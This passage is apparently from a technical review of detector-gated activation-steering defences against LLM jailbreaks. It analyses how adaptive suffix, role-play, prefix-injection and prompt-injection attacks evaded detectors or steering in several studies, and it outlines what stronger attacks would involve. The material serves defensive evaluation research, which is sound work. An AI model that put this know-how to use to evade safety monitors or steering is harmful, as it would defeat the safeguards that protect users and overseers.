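Bosco and Srinivasan infer that Falcon-Mamba's detector is more robust than Mistral's, but the evidence is weak because the search didn't target either detector. A separate attack that did target Falcon-Mamba's detector stopped it from firing on any of the attacked prompts. The comparison shows only that suffixes optimised against the steering step happened to evade one detector and not the other.

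The result for the steering looks stronger, but only 15 of the 100 prompts tested it, because the undefended model gave no harmful answer to the other 85. If the one successful attack against the gate was among those 15, the steering failed on 1 of 15, a failure rate with a 95% interval of about 1% to 30%.

The attacker who knew about the steering also did worse than the one who didn't. Judged by Llama Guard, the plain suffixes succeeded 6.0% of the time against the gate, and the informed attacker's suffixes 1.0%. On Mistral, judged by ShieldGemma, the plain suffixes succeeded 3.7% of the time behind a gate that fired on all of them in the single-seed run, and the informed attacker's suffixes succeeded 2.3% of the time against always-on steering. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but an informed attacker could have reused the plain suffixes.

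The rates may be low because steering leaves no working suffix for the attacker to find, or because the search was too short. Steering makes an agreeable opening less likely, which gives the search a harder starting point. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report how far the search lowered the loss or whether the loss was still falling at the end, so the low rates are weak evidence of what a longer search would achieve.

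### How strong the attack was

The gradient-based suffix attack was weak even on the undefended Mistral-7B. In another of Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, that model gave harmful answers to 26.5% of harmful requests with no attack, according to Llama Guard. Suffixes raised the rate to 41.0%. Prefix injection, a fixed template that needs no optimisation, reached 96.0%. The samples of requests differ, so the gaps are approximate, but the suffixes evidently added much less than the template did.

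A weak attack makes the steering look better than it is. Bosco and Srinivasan write that the suffixes optimised against always-on steering failed outright, and their 2.3% success rate does seem close to failure, but most of them would also have failed with no defence. If about 17% of the 300 suffixes work on the undefended model, that is roughly 50, and the 7 harmful answers mean that about one working suffix in seven also got past the steering. In the single-seed run, it was 5 out of 16, or nearly a third, if all five also worked without the steering.

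The steering on Mistral also backfired on role-play prompts that nobody had optimised against it, which is direct evidence that it is vulnerable. The search appended suffixes to plain requests and never started from such role-play prompts. The conclusion that an attacker can exploit only the detector therefore applies to these suffixes on this model, but is too strong as a general claim about the defence.

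The experiment also covers only one kind of intervention, adding a fixed vector at a fixed strength. A graded correction or a learned steering field depends on the activation it receives, so a suffix can change the correction as well as the model's reaction to it. A suffix can't change the correction in always-on steering, so those other designs may do worse than it did on Mistral.

### Two judges, two accounts

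In the single-seed run, the two judges give different estimates of how much protection the gate still provided. The steered-model suffixes succeeded 16.0% of the time without a defence and 12.0% with the gate, according to ShieldGemma. The corresponding rates from Llama Guard are 42.0% and 44.0%, which would mean that the gate provided no protection.

Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma here because they think Llama Guard wrongly scored refusals as harmful when they opened agreeably. This is plausible and consistent with the rise from 42 to 44. The gate can only change a reply when it steers, so on at least two requests Llama Guard must have scored the steered reply as harmful and the unsteered one as safe. The steering could have caused either harmful answers or refusals with agreeable openings.

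Other evidence counts against dismissing Llama Guard. The gap between the judges is just as wide without steering, where Llama Guard gives 41.0% for the plain suffixes and the other judge gives 16.0%, so steered refusals can't fully explain it. Bosco and Srinivasan also rely on Llama Guard for the plain attack, where its figure falls from 41.0% to 18.0%, and argue there that it does not misclassify an agreeable opening as compliance.

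Llama Guard also agreed with the human raters more closely than ShieldGemma did, but that comparison covered only Falcon-Mamba, so it doesn't show which judge is right about suffix attacks on Mistral.

The choice of judge makes little difference to the detector result, because the gate lost most of its protection on either judge's count. It could matter a great deal for the steering, because Bosco and Srinivasan report the always-on result only from ShieldGemma. They ran the same four judges on every condition, so the Llama Guard verdicts should exist. If Llama Guard's rate was also low, the evidence that the steering withstood the attack would be much stronger. If it was near 40%, readers would have to decide between the judges before drawing that conclusion.

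Both judges also saw only 64-token replies, so neither could count compliance that came later.

### Whether text can cancel a fixed push

To offset steering exactly, an attacker would need text that moves the activations by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tested something close to this. Akar added a steering vector to a model, recorded the resulting activations on the tokens just before the reply, and searched for a suffix that would produce the same activations without the vector. The thesis covers four models of about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

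Suffixes almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes the model answer in German. They only partly reproduced the effect of a vector that pushes away from refusal, which is the one an attacker would need here. The models usually avoided stock refusal phrases, but success was lower when a classifier checked whether the reply was actually a jailbreak. Text can evidently imitate some of a push away from refusal, but it may not be able to imitate all of it. Akar's suffixes also had no steering to overcome during the reply.

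*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that being able to control a model by steering does not by itself imply that some prompt could control it in the same way. This gives a defender some hope but no guarantee, because an attacker doesn't have to cancel the vector exactly. Any activation from which the steered model gives a harmful answer is enough.

A second experiment with gradients and always-on steering gave a result similar to the one on Mistral. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions contained in a web page or email. As the model reads a tool's output, the defence subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token in that output, without using a detector.

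Russinovich gave the attacker the exact steering direction and strength, and the attacker optimised suffixes through the defended model. The suffixes compromised 2 of 52 test cases (3.8%, 95% interval 1.1% to 13.0%). As on Mistral, the attack was weak. On the undefended model, the same suffixes succeeded in 22 of 52 cases, fewer than the 26 in which the injected instructions succeeded without any suffix.

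Russinovich also tried to weaken the steering itself. The defence restores each activation to its original length after subtracting the direction, so the steering turns a longer activation less. Directly lengthening the activations by 25% brought back some compromises, but the best text Russinovich found lengthened them by only about 1%, so text could hardly exploit this weakness.

Ordinary rewording worked much better than gradient-based optimisation. A search over 24 wordings per sample took over the agent's tools in 3 of 18 samples. For a subtler attack, which keeps the agent's tool call but changes a value in it, the search succeeded in 13 of 18. Russinovich attributes this mainly to mild wordings, which differ from the authoritative ones used to fit the direction.

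Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, so the rates don't carry over. But the pattern resembles the one on Mistral, where role-play prompts defeated the steering and optimised suffixes mostly failed. When a simpler attack does better than a gradient search, the tester should suspect that the search is weak. The low rates in both experiments may partly reflect how hard it is to find a good suffix token by token.

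### What a stronger test would add

The most useful addition would be a joint attack on the detector and the steering. On Mistral, Bosco and Srinivasan ran the attack on the plain model and the attack on the steering, but not the joint attack. The joint attack would measure the gate's worst case, for which 15.3% is a lower bound.

Two additions would take less compute because they need no new search. Running the existing suffixes against detect-then-refuse, with the same detector, would show how many of the 46 successes came from prompts that the detector missed entirely. If the gate is all-or-nothing, that number should be at least 39. A much lower number would mean that the gate was steering at some layers when it failed. Logging the layers at which the gate steered on each prompt would answer the same question directly.

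Publishing Llama Guard's verdicts on the saved replies from always-on steering would fill the most important gap in the results. Human raters could also read a sample of the saved replies on which the two judges disagree. Generating longer replies from the same suffixes would show whether the steering keeps working after the first 64 tokens.

Testing the steering itself properly requires a stronger attack. The search could start from role-play or prefix-injection prompts, which already work on the undefended model, and it could reward harmful content throughout the reply instead of an agreeable opening. A stronger attack would also reduce the number of suffixes needed. At the rate seen on Mistral, a tester would need about 2,100 suffixes to collect 50 failures of always-on steering. If the attack beat the undefended model 96% of the time, and one in seven of those successes still got past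 the steering, as on Mistral, about 370 would be enough.

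## When the detector fires and the answer is still harmful

Steering can fail even when the detector works and nobody has optimised a prompt against either part. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate with published jailbreak templates, which don't adapt to the defence. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the detector fired on every harmful request inside these templates, so the steering always ran and every harmful answer was a failure of the intervention.

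### Steering that doesn't suit the attack

The table shows attack success for role-play and fictional framing (presenting the request as part of a story), with 200 requests per attack.

| Model | Role-play, undefended | Role-play, gated | Fictional framing, undefended | Fictional framing, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 81.5% | 30.0% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 1.0% |
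| Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 78.0% | 96.5% | 81.5% |

On Mistral, the same vector at the same strength stopped most prefix-injection attacks, so it can produce refusals, though not against every attack. Under role-play, at least 29 of the 200 requests got a safe answer without steering and a harmful one with it.

This kind of steering can fail when the model opens with a disclaimer and then complies, as Falcon-Mamba did. With steering on, 169 of its 200 role-play replies opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without it, but Llama Guard still classified 60 replies as harmful. Only 31 replies did not open with a disclaimer, so at least 29 of the harmful ones must have done so.

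Bosco and Srinivasan think that the role-play template adds its own component to the activations, which adding the refusal direction doesn't remove. At Mistral's attention output, where the gate steers, the persona and refusal directions are almost unrelated (cosine similarity −0.11). In a single run with a stronger persona template, adding the refusal direction alone lowered Mistral's attack success from 97.0% to 77.0%, while removing the persona component instead lowered it only to 96.0%. Doing both lowered it to 5.0%, which suggests that the defence needed to act on both directions.

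This accounts for steering that doesn't help, but not for steering that makes a model answer requests it had refused. Strong steering in any direction might disturb refusal. On RWKV-6, a random vector raised prefix-injection success from 47.5% to 82.5%, while a refusal vector of the same size lowered it to 17.5%. Nearly all the replies were coherent, but the test used only 40 prompts. Repeating the role-play test on Mistral with a random vector would show whether random steering also raises attack success there.

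### Too much strength

Increasing the intervention's strength eventually stops helping, and on Mistral this happens at a low strength. The table shows attack success under prefix injection, with 100 requests at each strength.

| Steering strength | Attack success | Coherent replies | Coherent and judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 100.0% | 39% |
| 2 (deployed) | 15.0% | 100.0% | 15% |
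| 3 | 78.0% | 89.0% | 67% to 78% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 40.0% | 27% to 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. At strength 3, only 11 replies were incoherent, so at least 67 of the 78 successes were coherent answers that the judge considered harmful, and most of the protection was gone. At strength 4, at most 40 of the 87 successes were coherent, so more than half were incoherent. The attack success rate therefore rises from strength 3 to strength 4 even though the number of coherent harmful answers falls.

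Bosco and Srinivasan tested no strengths between 2 and 3, so it is unclear how much room the deployed setting leaves for error. Llama-3.1-8B has a wider margin. Its attack success stayed at 7.0% or below at every strength from 0.5 to 4, although only 63.0% of replies were coherent at 4. Llama Guard classified none of the replies at that strength as harmful, including the incoherent ones. Because the judge scores incoherent text differently on different models, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting the incoherent share from the attack success rate.

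### Replies longer than the calibration

Bosco and Srinivasan chose the gate's strength using 64-token replies. When they generated 256 tokens on Falcon-Mamba, the deployed strength of 4 no longer worked properly.

| Steering strength | Prefix-injection success | Role-play success | Coherent replies, prefix injection | Coherent replies, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
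| 1 | 99.0% | 89.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 (deployed) | 17.5% | 55.0% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 64 tokens, the deployed gate had allowed 5.0% and 30.0%. The paper attributes the increase partly to replies that open with a disclaimer and later comply. But incoherent text must account for more than half of the role-play figure, because at most 23.5% of the replies were both coherent and harmful.

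Broken text gives an attacker little, but a harmless user who triggers the detector would probably get it too. None of the tested strengths both protects the model and keeps long replies coherent. Strength 3, which was not tested, might do better. At strengths 1 and 2, role-play attacks succeeded more often than they did without the defence, and the text was almost entirely coherent, so weak steering may make attacks more successful on Falcon-Mamba as well.

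### A direction that can't produce a refusal

The judge scored attacks on conditional activation steering (CAST) as 100.0% successful, but the replies were mostly incoherent, so the score reflects broken text rather than jailbreaks. It is also weak evidence about CAST as published, because Bosco and Srinivasan tested their own reimplementation. They used their own detector and a direction estimated from Falcon-Mamba's residual stream, whereas Lee and colleagues built CAST for transformers and estimated its behaviour vector differently.

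Part of the problem was that Bosco and Srinivasan set the strength to 4, the value they used for their own gate. At strength 2, attack success against the reimplementation under prefix injection was 41.0%. The rest of the problem seems to come from how they estimated the direction. On Falcon-Mamba, with the size and place of the push held fixed, attack success was 6.0% with a direction estimated from the layer's fresh output and 100.0% with one estimated from the residual stream. On Mistral, the figures were 23.0% and 48.0%.

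A poor direction doesn't always make the text incoherent. On Zamba2-7B, a small push along a direction from the residual stream cut attack success from 36.7% to 1.7%. A push 50% larger raised it to 88.3%, and 98.3% of those replies were coherent. Both settings would have passed a coherence screen, so a tester also has to check attack success slightly above and below the chosen strength.

Some models may have no useful refusal direction. Codestral-Mamba-7B is a code model with light safety training that rarely refuses harmful requests. The detector fired on every jailbroken request, but steering never produced a refusal. Weak steering left the replies unchanged, and stronger steering made them incoherent. This kind of steering amplifies refusal behaviour that the model has already learned, so a builder should first check that the undefended model refuses plain harmful requests.

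### Telling these failures apart in a log

All of these failures look the same in a log that records only whether the detector fired, whether the steering ran and whether the judge found harm. A researcher can tell them apart by reading the replies and repeating the run with one setting changed.

| Cause | Pattern in the logged replies | Run that helps confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction doesn't suit the attack | Coherent text, often a disclaimer followed by compliance, under some attacks but not others | Other attack types at the same strength |
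| Strength too high | More harmful or broken replies than at a lower strength | The same prompts at several strengths |
| Replies longer than in calibration | A safe opening followed by harmful or broken text | Separate verdicts on the first 64 tokens and the whole reply |
| Badly estimated direction | Broken text under every attack, while unsteered harmless replies stay coherent | A differently estimated direction of the same size |
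| No refusal to amplify | Unchanged replies at low strength, broken ones at high strength | Plain harmful requests without steering |

The patterns can overlap. In role-play on Falcon-Mamba at 256 tokens, the direction is unsuitable and the strength breaks long replies, so fixing only one of these might not restore the protection.

### Why a model can register harm without refusing

A detector and a steering vector need different properties. A detector's direction $w$ works if harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart along it, relative to the spread within each group. A steering vector $v$ works if moving the activation along it makes a refusal more likely. If $z(h)$ measures how strongly the model tends to refuse from activation $h$, then for a small push

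$$\text{separation} = w^{\top}(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad \text{effect on refusal} \approx \alpha\,\nabla z(h)^{\top}v,$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average activation. The separation depends on the prompts that produced the activations, and the effect depends on what later layers do with them. A probe trained only to separate the groups has no reason to find a direction that those layers use.

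Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an extreme case outside safety. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, which also separated them perfectly, made the model refuse *less* often. One internal feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it did not change how often the model refused.

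They also report a small but consistent alignment between a detection direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 on this model. They built both directions from the output weights for short lists of words, and three words appear in both lists. If the weights for different words were unrelated and of equal length, those shared words alone would give a similarity of about 0.11, so the alignment may come entirely from the choice of words.

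A low similarity between a detection direction and a steering direction doesn't prove that steering will fail. Galeone and colleagues could switch the format of a model's output with a direction that also detected the format, even though that direction was nearly unrelated to a detection direction built separately from activations. They conclude that the angle between the two doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable, so a builder has to test a vector by steering with it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that the directions that best detect which values a reply emphasises are nearly unrelated to those that change the emphasis.

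These studies don't involve harmful requests, and most of Galeone and colleagues' experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition on small models. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a more direct test. In Falcon-Mamba, a quantity called the step size controls how much each token changes the running state, and a probe can detect harm from it well. When they replaced it with a constant, which carried no information about the prompt, the refusal rate on 24 harmful requests barely changed, from 91.7% to 95.8%. A developer could build a good detector on the step size even though refusal doesn't depend on it.

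Role-play prompts may suppress a model's refusal signal while leaving its harm signal high, so a detector could fire on a request that the model is about to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in successful persona jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Both signals were strong again during the reply, but the models still completed the harmful answer.

If the model's own refusal signal can return without stopping the reply, one added by steering may fail in the same way. However, the measurements are correlational. Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the refusal signal may have been too brief to affect the reply, whereas steering is present at every token.

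The opening tokens are probably important too. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) applied always-on steering for harmless purposes, such as refusing fewer ordinary requests or producing valid JSON. Both kinds of steering made three open models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though the attackers couldn't see or change the steering. Attack success rose to nearly 99% in some cases. Xiong and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shift in the first few tokens away from refusal.

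On Falcon-Mamba, steering shifted the opening of replies towards refusal, but many replies still became harmful later. A safe opening therefore doesn't guarantee a safe reply, even if a compliant opening makes a harmful reply more likely. A builder who adds formatting steering to a gated model should repeat the safety test with both the gated defence and the formatting steering on, because the formatting vector could weaken refusal steering that the builder calibrated without it.

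### The case for a fixed refusal

All the failures above require the model to keep writing after the detector fires. Detect-then-refuse ends the exchange at that point, so role-play instructions, an overly strong intervention or a long reply can't turn a detected request into a harmful answer.

In Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison on Falcon-Mamba, detect-then-refuse and the steering gate both had an attack success rate of 0%. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of difficult harmless questions, over-refusal rates were 47.5% for detect-then-refuse and 46.3% for steering. Bosco and Srinivasan measured attack success with a keyword check and confirmed it with Llama Guard on 50 replies. With zero successes in 50, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so this result is consistent with the gate's 5.0% attack success rate under prefix injection in their main test.

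With the same detector, detect-then-refuse would have outperformed steering. Its attack success rate would have been zero in every gated cell of the role-play and fictional-framing table, because the detector fired on all those requests. On Mistral, replacing the steering with a fixed message would have cut role-play attack success from 78.0% to zero. The advantage would also remain for long replies, since the detector runs once, before the model writes anything.

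A fixed refusal can't help with requests that the detector misses. On Mistral, most of the successful suffixes optimised against steering worked by evading the detector, so changing the intervention would have stopped few of them. The argument for a fixed refusal is only that it does at least as well as steering on every harmful request the detector catches.

### What steering could still offer

The steered model refused 94% of the OR-Bench-hard questions that the detector wrongly flagged. The results therefore don't support the main argument for steering, which is that it could treat false alarms more gently, for example by giving a cautious or partial answer to a harmless chemistry question instead of a fixed message. The model answered the remaining 6%, which accounts for the gap of about one percentage point between the two defences. Bosco and Srinivasan don't say whether those answers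 were useful.

They also found that steering Falcon-Mamba below the deployed strength didn't protect it, and steering above that strength broke the text. Llama-3.1-8B looks more promising for milder steering, because a quarter of the deployed strength stopped most of the prefix-injection attacks that succeeded without steering. Nobody has reported how the weaker steering affects harmless questions that trigger the detector. A partial answer to a harmful request could still contain some of the harmful information, and a judge that only labels replies safe or unsafe can't measure how much.

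Another possible advantage of steering is that attackers have more trouble telling when the detector has fired. A fixed refusal message reveals this, which helps someone searching by trial and error for a prompt that evades the detector. A steered refusal in the model's own words is harder to distinguish from an ordinary one. This doesn't help against a white-box attacker, who can compute the detector's score directly, and a builder could get some of the same benefit by varying the refusal message.

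A developer who mainly wants to help users whose requests are wrongly flagged can also send flagged requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with its biology safeguards. To justify steering instead, the developer would need a test showing that people find steered answers to wrongly flagged questions more useful than the weaker model's answers, with full-length replies and the same attack success rate.

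## What tests of other gated defences found

On Mistral-7B, suffixes optimised through the steering got past the gate mostly because the detector missed them. Adaptive tests of other defences also broke several detectors, but few of those tests attacked an intervention.

Earlier research gives little reason to trust a detector that nobody has attacked. Bailey and colleagues, cited by Derya and Sunar, found that adaptive attacks could systematically bypass monitors of a model's activations. *The Attacker Moves Second* found much the same for jailbreak defences.

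### The tests side by side

Some of the tests cover a detector without an intervention, and three of those detectors have not yet been mentioned in this report. Derya and Sunar propose RTV as a replacement for JBShield. MTK comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose method of setting thresholds appeared earlier. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SALO, which reads the activations of every token in the prompt across several layers.

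In all these tests, the attacker could read both the model and the defence. "Detector" means that the attacker searched for ways to evade the detector and make the model comply, without accounting for any intervention. "Both" means that the attacker also searched for ways to counter the intervention. A dash means that the developers or testers don't give the figure with the result.

| Defence | Part targeted | Undefended | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Attacked prompts | Who ran the test |
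|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRS-Rem | Both | 79.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% to 14.0% | 100 | Developers (Wei and colleagues) |
| Learned steering field | Intervention | 63.3% | 7.1% | 12.6% | – | Developers (Chen and colleagues) |
| Learned steering field | Both | 63.3% | 7.1% | 15.5% | – | Developers (Chen and colleagues) |
| JBShield, detection only | Detector | 53.4% | – | 53.4% | 88 | Rivals (Derya and Sunar) |
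| JBShield with mitigation | Detector | 53.4% | – | 30.7% | 88 | Rivals (Derya and Sunar) |
| RTV | Detector | About 95% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 100 | Developers (Derya and Sunar) |
| Four older detectors | Detector | 57% to 92% | – | 48% to 92% | 500 | Rivals (Zhang and colleagues) |
| MTK | Detector | 72% and 88% | – | 17% and 13% | 500 | Developers (Zhang and colleagues) |
| SALO | Detector | – | – | 7% | – | Developers (Hu and colleagues) |
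| CounterSteer | Intervention | 42.3% | – | 3.8% | 52 | Developer (Russinovich) |

CounterSteer isn't gated, so its result concerns only an intervention. The steering-field figures aren't simply the share of attacks that succeeded, because they come from StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how useful a harmful answer is.

### An optimised image that added nothing

Wei and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on JRS-Rem with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attacker optimised one patch to cover the top quarter of every image in 100 harmful requests, optimising through the removal step and penalising patches that would trigger it. Three weightings of that penalty gave success rates of 14.0%, 6.0% and 12.0%, compared with 12.0% for a patch optimised without knowledge of the defence. They conclude that knowing the defence gave the attacker only a limited advantage.

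However, the patch doesn't seem to have helped the attack even when there was no defence. Patched images succeeded on 79.0% of requests, compared with 84.9% for unpatched images of the same kind in the main experiment. With JRS-Rem on, the rates were 12.0% with the patch and 12.4% without. The samples differ, so the patch may not have weakened the attack, but it evidently added little. It may have covered part of the picture that made the jailbreak work.

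Results from an attack this weak can't show that JRS-Rem would withstand a strong one. They also fail the check on informed attackers described earlier, because the attacker with the middle weighting did half as well as the uninformed one. A 14.0% rate on 100 requests has a 95% interval of 8.5% to 22.1%, so the differences between weightings could be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues don't report how often the detector fired on the patched images, but they did test a more sensitive detector on unpatched ones. They lowered the threshold to zero, so that the defence removed any shift towards a jailbreak, and attack success fell only from 12.4% to 11.4%. Most of the attacks that got past the defence on unpatched images therefore succeeded because the intervention failed, rather than because the detector missed them.

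A successful attack on the detector would still do far more damage. An image that kept its jailbreaking effect without triggering the removal would reach an undefended model and succeed around 85% of the time. The patch search targeted such images and found none, which is mildly encouraging, but the attacker could change only the image, not the text.

### A search that stopped too early

Chen and colleagues attacked their learned steering field on Mistral-7B in two ways. The first attack searched for suffixes that made the steered model comply. The second, described earlier, also searched for activations that the field barely corrects. The StrongREJECT score rose from 7.10% with ordinary suffixes to 12.55% with the first attack and 15.54% with the second.

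The defence therefore kept most of its effect. It lowered the score by 56 points against ordinary suffixes and by about 48 against the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues don't report the stronger attack's score on the undefended model, so the second figure assumes it would be 63.34%, the same as for ordinary suffixes.

The reported losses suggest that the first search was incomplete. It ended at a loss of 0.96, and the second search ended at 0.82. The second search used the same objective plus an extra term that can't be negative, so its suffixes must have had an average compliance loss of 0.82 or less, which is better than the first search achieved on that objective alone.

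So an attacker working against the steering alone could achieve more than 12.55%. The gap between the two attacks is also hard to interpret, because the second may have done better by finding weak spots in the field or just by searching further. Running both searches until the loss stops falling would separate these explanations.

### JBShield: evading one score of two

Derya and Sunar tried three attacks on JBShield, which flags a prompt only when its toxic and jailbreak scores are both high. They used Llama-3-8B and 100 harmful requests. Each attack failed to produce a usable suffix for some requests, and they calculated success rates only over the suffixes they obtained. The last column below converts their rates to shares of all 100 requests.

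| What the search tried to lower | Suffixes obtained | Harmful answer and not flagged | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal signal | 98 | 6.1% | 6% |
| JBShield's toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47% |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47% |

Derya and Sunar conclude that an attacker needs to suppress refusal and evade the detector together. The last column doesn't support this, because attacking the toxic score alone worked on as many requests as the combined attack. The combined attack has a higher rate only because it produced fewer suffixes.

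The result suggests that JBShield's toxic score and the model's refusal depend partly on the same signal. The second search did not reward compliance, yet half of its suffixes got a harmful answer. JBShield derives its toxic direction from the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues derive the refusal direction, so some overlap is likely. The overlap isn't complete, though, since suffixes that suppressed refusal left the toxic score above its threshold more than 90% of the time.

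The detector stopped none of the 88 suffixes from the combined attack, so their 53.4% success rate would have been the same with no defence. Recalibrating JBShield on samples of different sizes didn't fix this, as new attacks on the recalibrated versions succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

JBShield's mitigation did better, cutting the rate from 53.4% to 30.7%. It uses two pushes with separate triggers. One strengthens the toxic concept when the toxic score is high, and the other weakens the jailbreak concept when the jailbreak score is high. The attack kept the toxic score low, but the jailbreak score was high on all 88 suffixes. If the triggers worked as described, only the push against the jailbreak concept ran, and it ran every time.

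This half of the intervention reduced the number of successes from 47 to 27. The search hadn't tried to overcome it, so 27 is a lower bound for an attacker who does. Steering did better than detection alone because it had a looser trigger, so the comparison isn't evidence that steering is better than a fixed refusal. A fixed refusal that used the jailbreak score alone would have blocked all 88 suffixes. Such a trigger might also block many harmless requests, which Derya and Sunar didn't measure.

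### Detectors tested alone

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, attacking four existing detectors and their own. HiddenDetect measures similarity to a refusal direction, GradSafe compares gradients, and HSF is a small classifier on the last layer. SaP learns a region of safe activations at one layer and flags any prompt outside it. MTK ranks reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt at each layer and checks for unusual changes in the rank of the nearest harmless ones.

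The table gives their results on Llama 2 7B. The last column is the share of adaptive suffixes that got a harmful answer from the model, whether or not the detector flagged them.

| Detector | Ordinary suffixes caught | Adaptive suffixes caught | Adaptive suffixes that worked on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% |
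| HSF | 38% | 28% | 67% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 72% |

On Vicuna-7B, the four older detectors caught none of the adaptive suffixes, while MTK caught 85%. Detection rates on ordinary suffixes are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do against an informed attacker. HSF had the lowest detection rate on ordinary suffixes but the highest of the four on adaptive ones.

However, the comparison favours MTK. An attacker could follow the gradient of each older detector's own score, but MTK's score uses ranks, which change in jumps and have no useful gradient. The attack on MTK therefore used a smooth approximation of the score, and its lower success could partly be due to a poor approximation. Zhang and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they used the strongest approximation they had tried. A gradient-free search on MTK's real score would be a better check.

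They also chose the weighting that produced the most harmful answers, then measured how many of those attacks MTK caught. A different weighting might have produced fewer harmful answers but more that MTK missed. The 17% for MTK on Llama 2 is the product of two averages, a method with the problems described earlier. MTK missed 24% of the suffixes, so the true rate could be anywhere up to 24%. On Vicuna, the true rate is between 3% and 15%.

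**RTV** measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers are unusual for both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. RTV deliberately lets plain harmful requests through because it relies on the model to refuse them.

RTV caught all 164 suffixes that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield. When they attacked RTV directly, the better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%). The attacks made the model comply about 95% of the time, so most of the failures occurred because RTV caught the attack.

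Derya and Sunar explain this by arguing that the attacker's two goals conflict, because looking harmless to RTV requires the alignment that suppressing refusal removes. Their own measurements at layer 18 are evidence against this. The attack on JBShield raised the alignment of harmful prompts from negative to about zero, so suppressing refusal moved them closer to the harmless prompts, which had positive alignment. By layer 32, the same prompts had moved back towards the harmful side. The attacker's difficulty may be in controlling both early and late layers with one suffix.

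The attacks on RTV were designed only to make a prompt look harmless. RTV would also pass a prompt that looks like a plain harmful request, and rewording the request may be easier than either approach. RTV missed 42% of 50 prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request in fluent language and was not designed to evade RTV. JBShield's detector missed 23% of them.

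**SALO** relies on the fact that a suffix can't change the activations of the request it follows, because attention only looks back. SALO computes a set of features at every position, keeps the highest value $v_j$ of each, and combines them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j v_j + b\Big), \qquad v_j \ge \text{highest value of feature } j \text{ within the request}.$$

A suffix can raise a feature's highest value but can't bring it below the level the request has already set. It can therefore lower the score only by raising features with negative weights. This makes suffix attacks harder, but an attacker can avoid the restriction by rewording the request, which changes its activations.

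Hu and colleagues report that SALO caught 84.3% of suffixes optimised to evade it, compared with 85.4% to 96.5% of ordinary suffixes, depending on the model. The adaptive attack therefore gained little. When a suffix did evade SALO, the model's reply often didn't address the request. For example, the model answered a question about manipulating markets with a reply about a programming tool. Hu and colleagues infer that hiding the harmful intent from SALO also destroys that intent.

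That inference is too strong for the evidence. The search used a single weighting that put evasion ahead of compliance, which tends to favour suffixes that evade the detector but don't make the model comply. The 7% success rate is also ambiguous. If it is a share of all attacked prompts, then up to 45% of the suffixes that evaded SALO still got a harmful answer, which doesn't fit the claim that evasion destroys the request. If it is a share of the suffixes that evaded SALO, the overall rate is only about 1%.

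### The blind-spot argument

The argument by Mitra that a gate misses whatever looks benign to it applies to any gate that reads a single layer and compares the activation $h$ with a benign reference $R$:

$$g(h) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the distance from } h \text{ to } R \text{ exceeds } \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an attack keeps $h$ within $\tau$ of the reference, $g(h)$ is zero and the defence does nothing.

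Stated this way, the argument is nearly true by definition, since every detector misses the inputs it scores as safe. It does not show whether any prompt inside the reference also gets a harmful answer.

Mitra's proof sketch fills the gap with an experimental claim that prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, produces activations that such gates classify as benign. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra calls this and other experimental results unsupported, but adds that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. That is true of the conditional claim that a gate misses whatever falls inside its reference, but not of the sketch, because it relies on prefilling as its example.

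The sketch has a second problem, which would remain even if the experiments had been sound. It describes two ways the defence can fail. Either the activation moves into the benign region, or it moves outside that region and the defence applies a badly aimed correction. The sketch's conclusion, that the gate does not fire in either case, is wrong for the second case. There the defence does respond, but with the wrong correction, so the failure is in the intervention.

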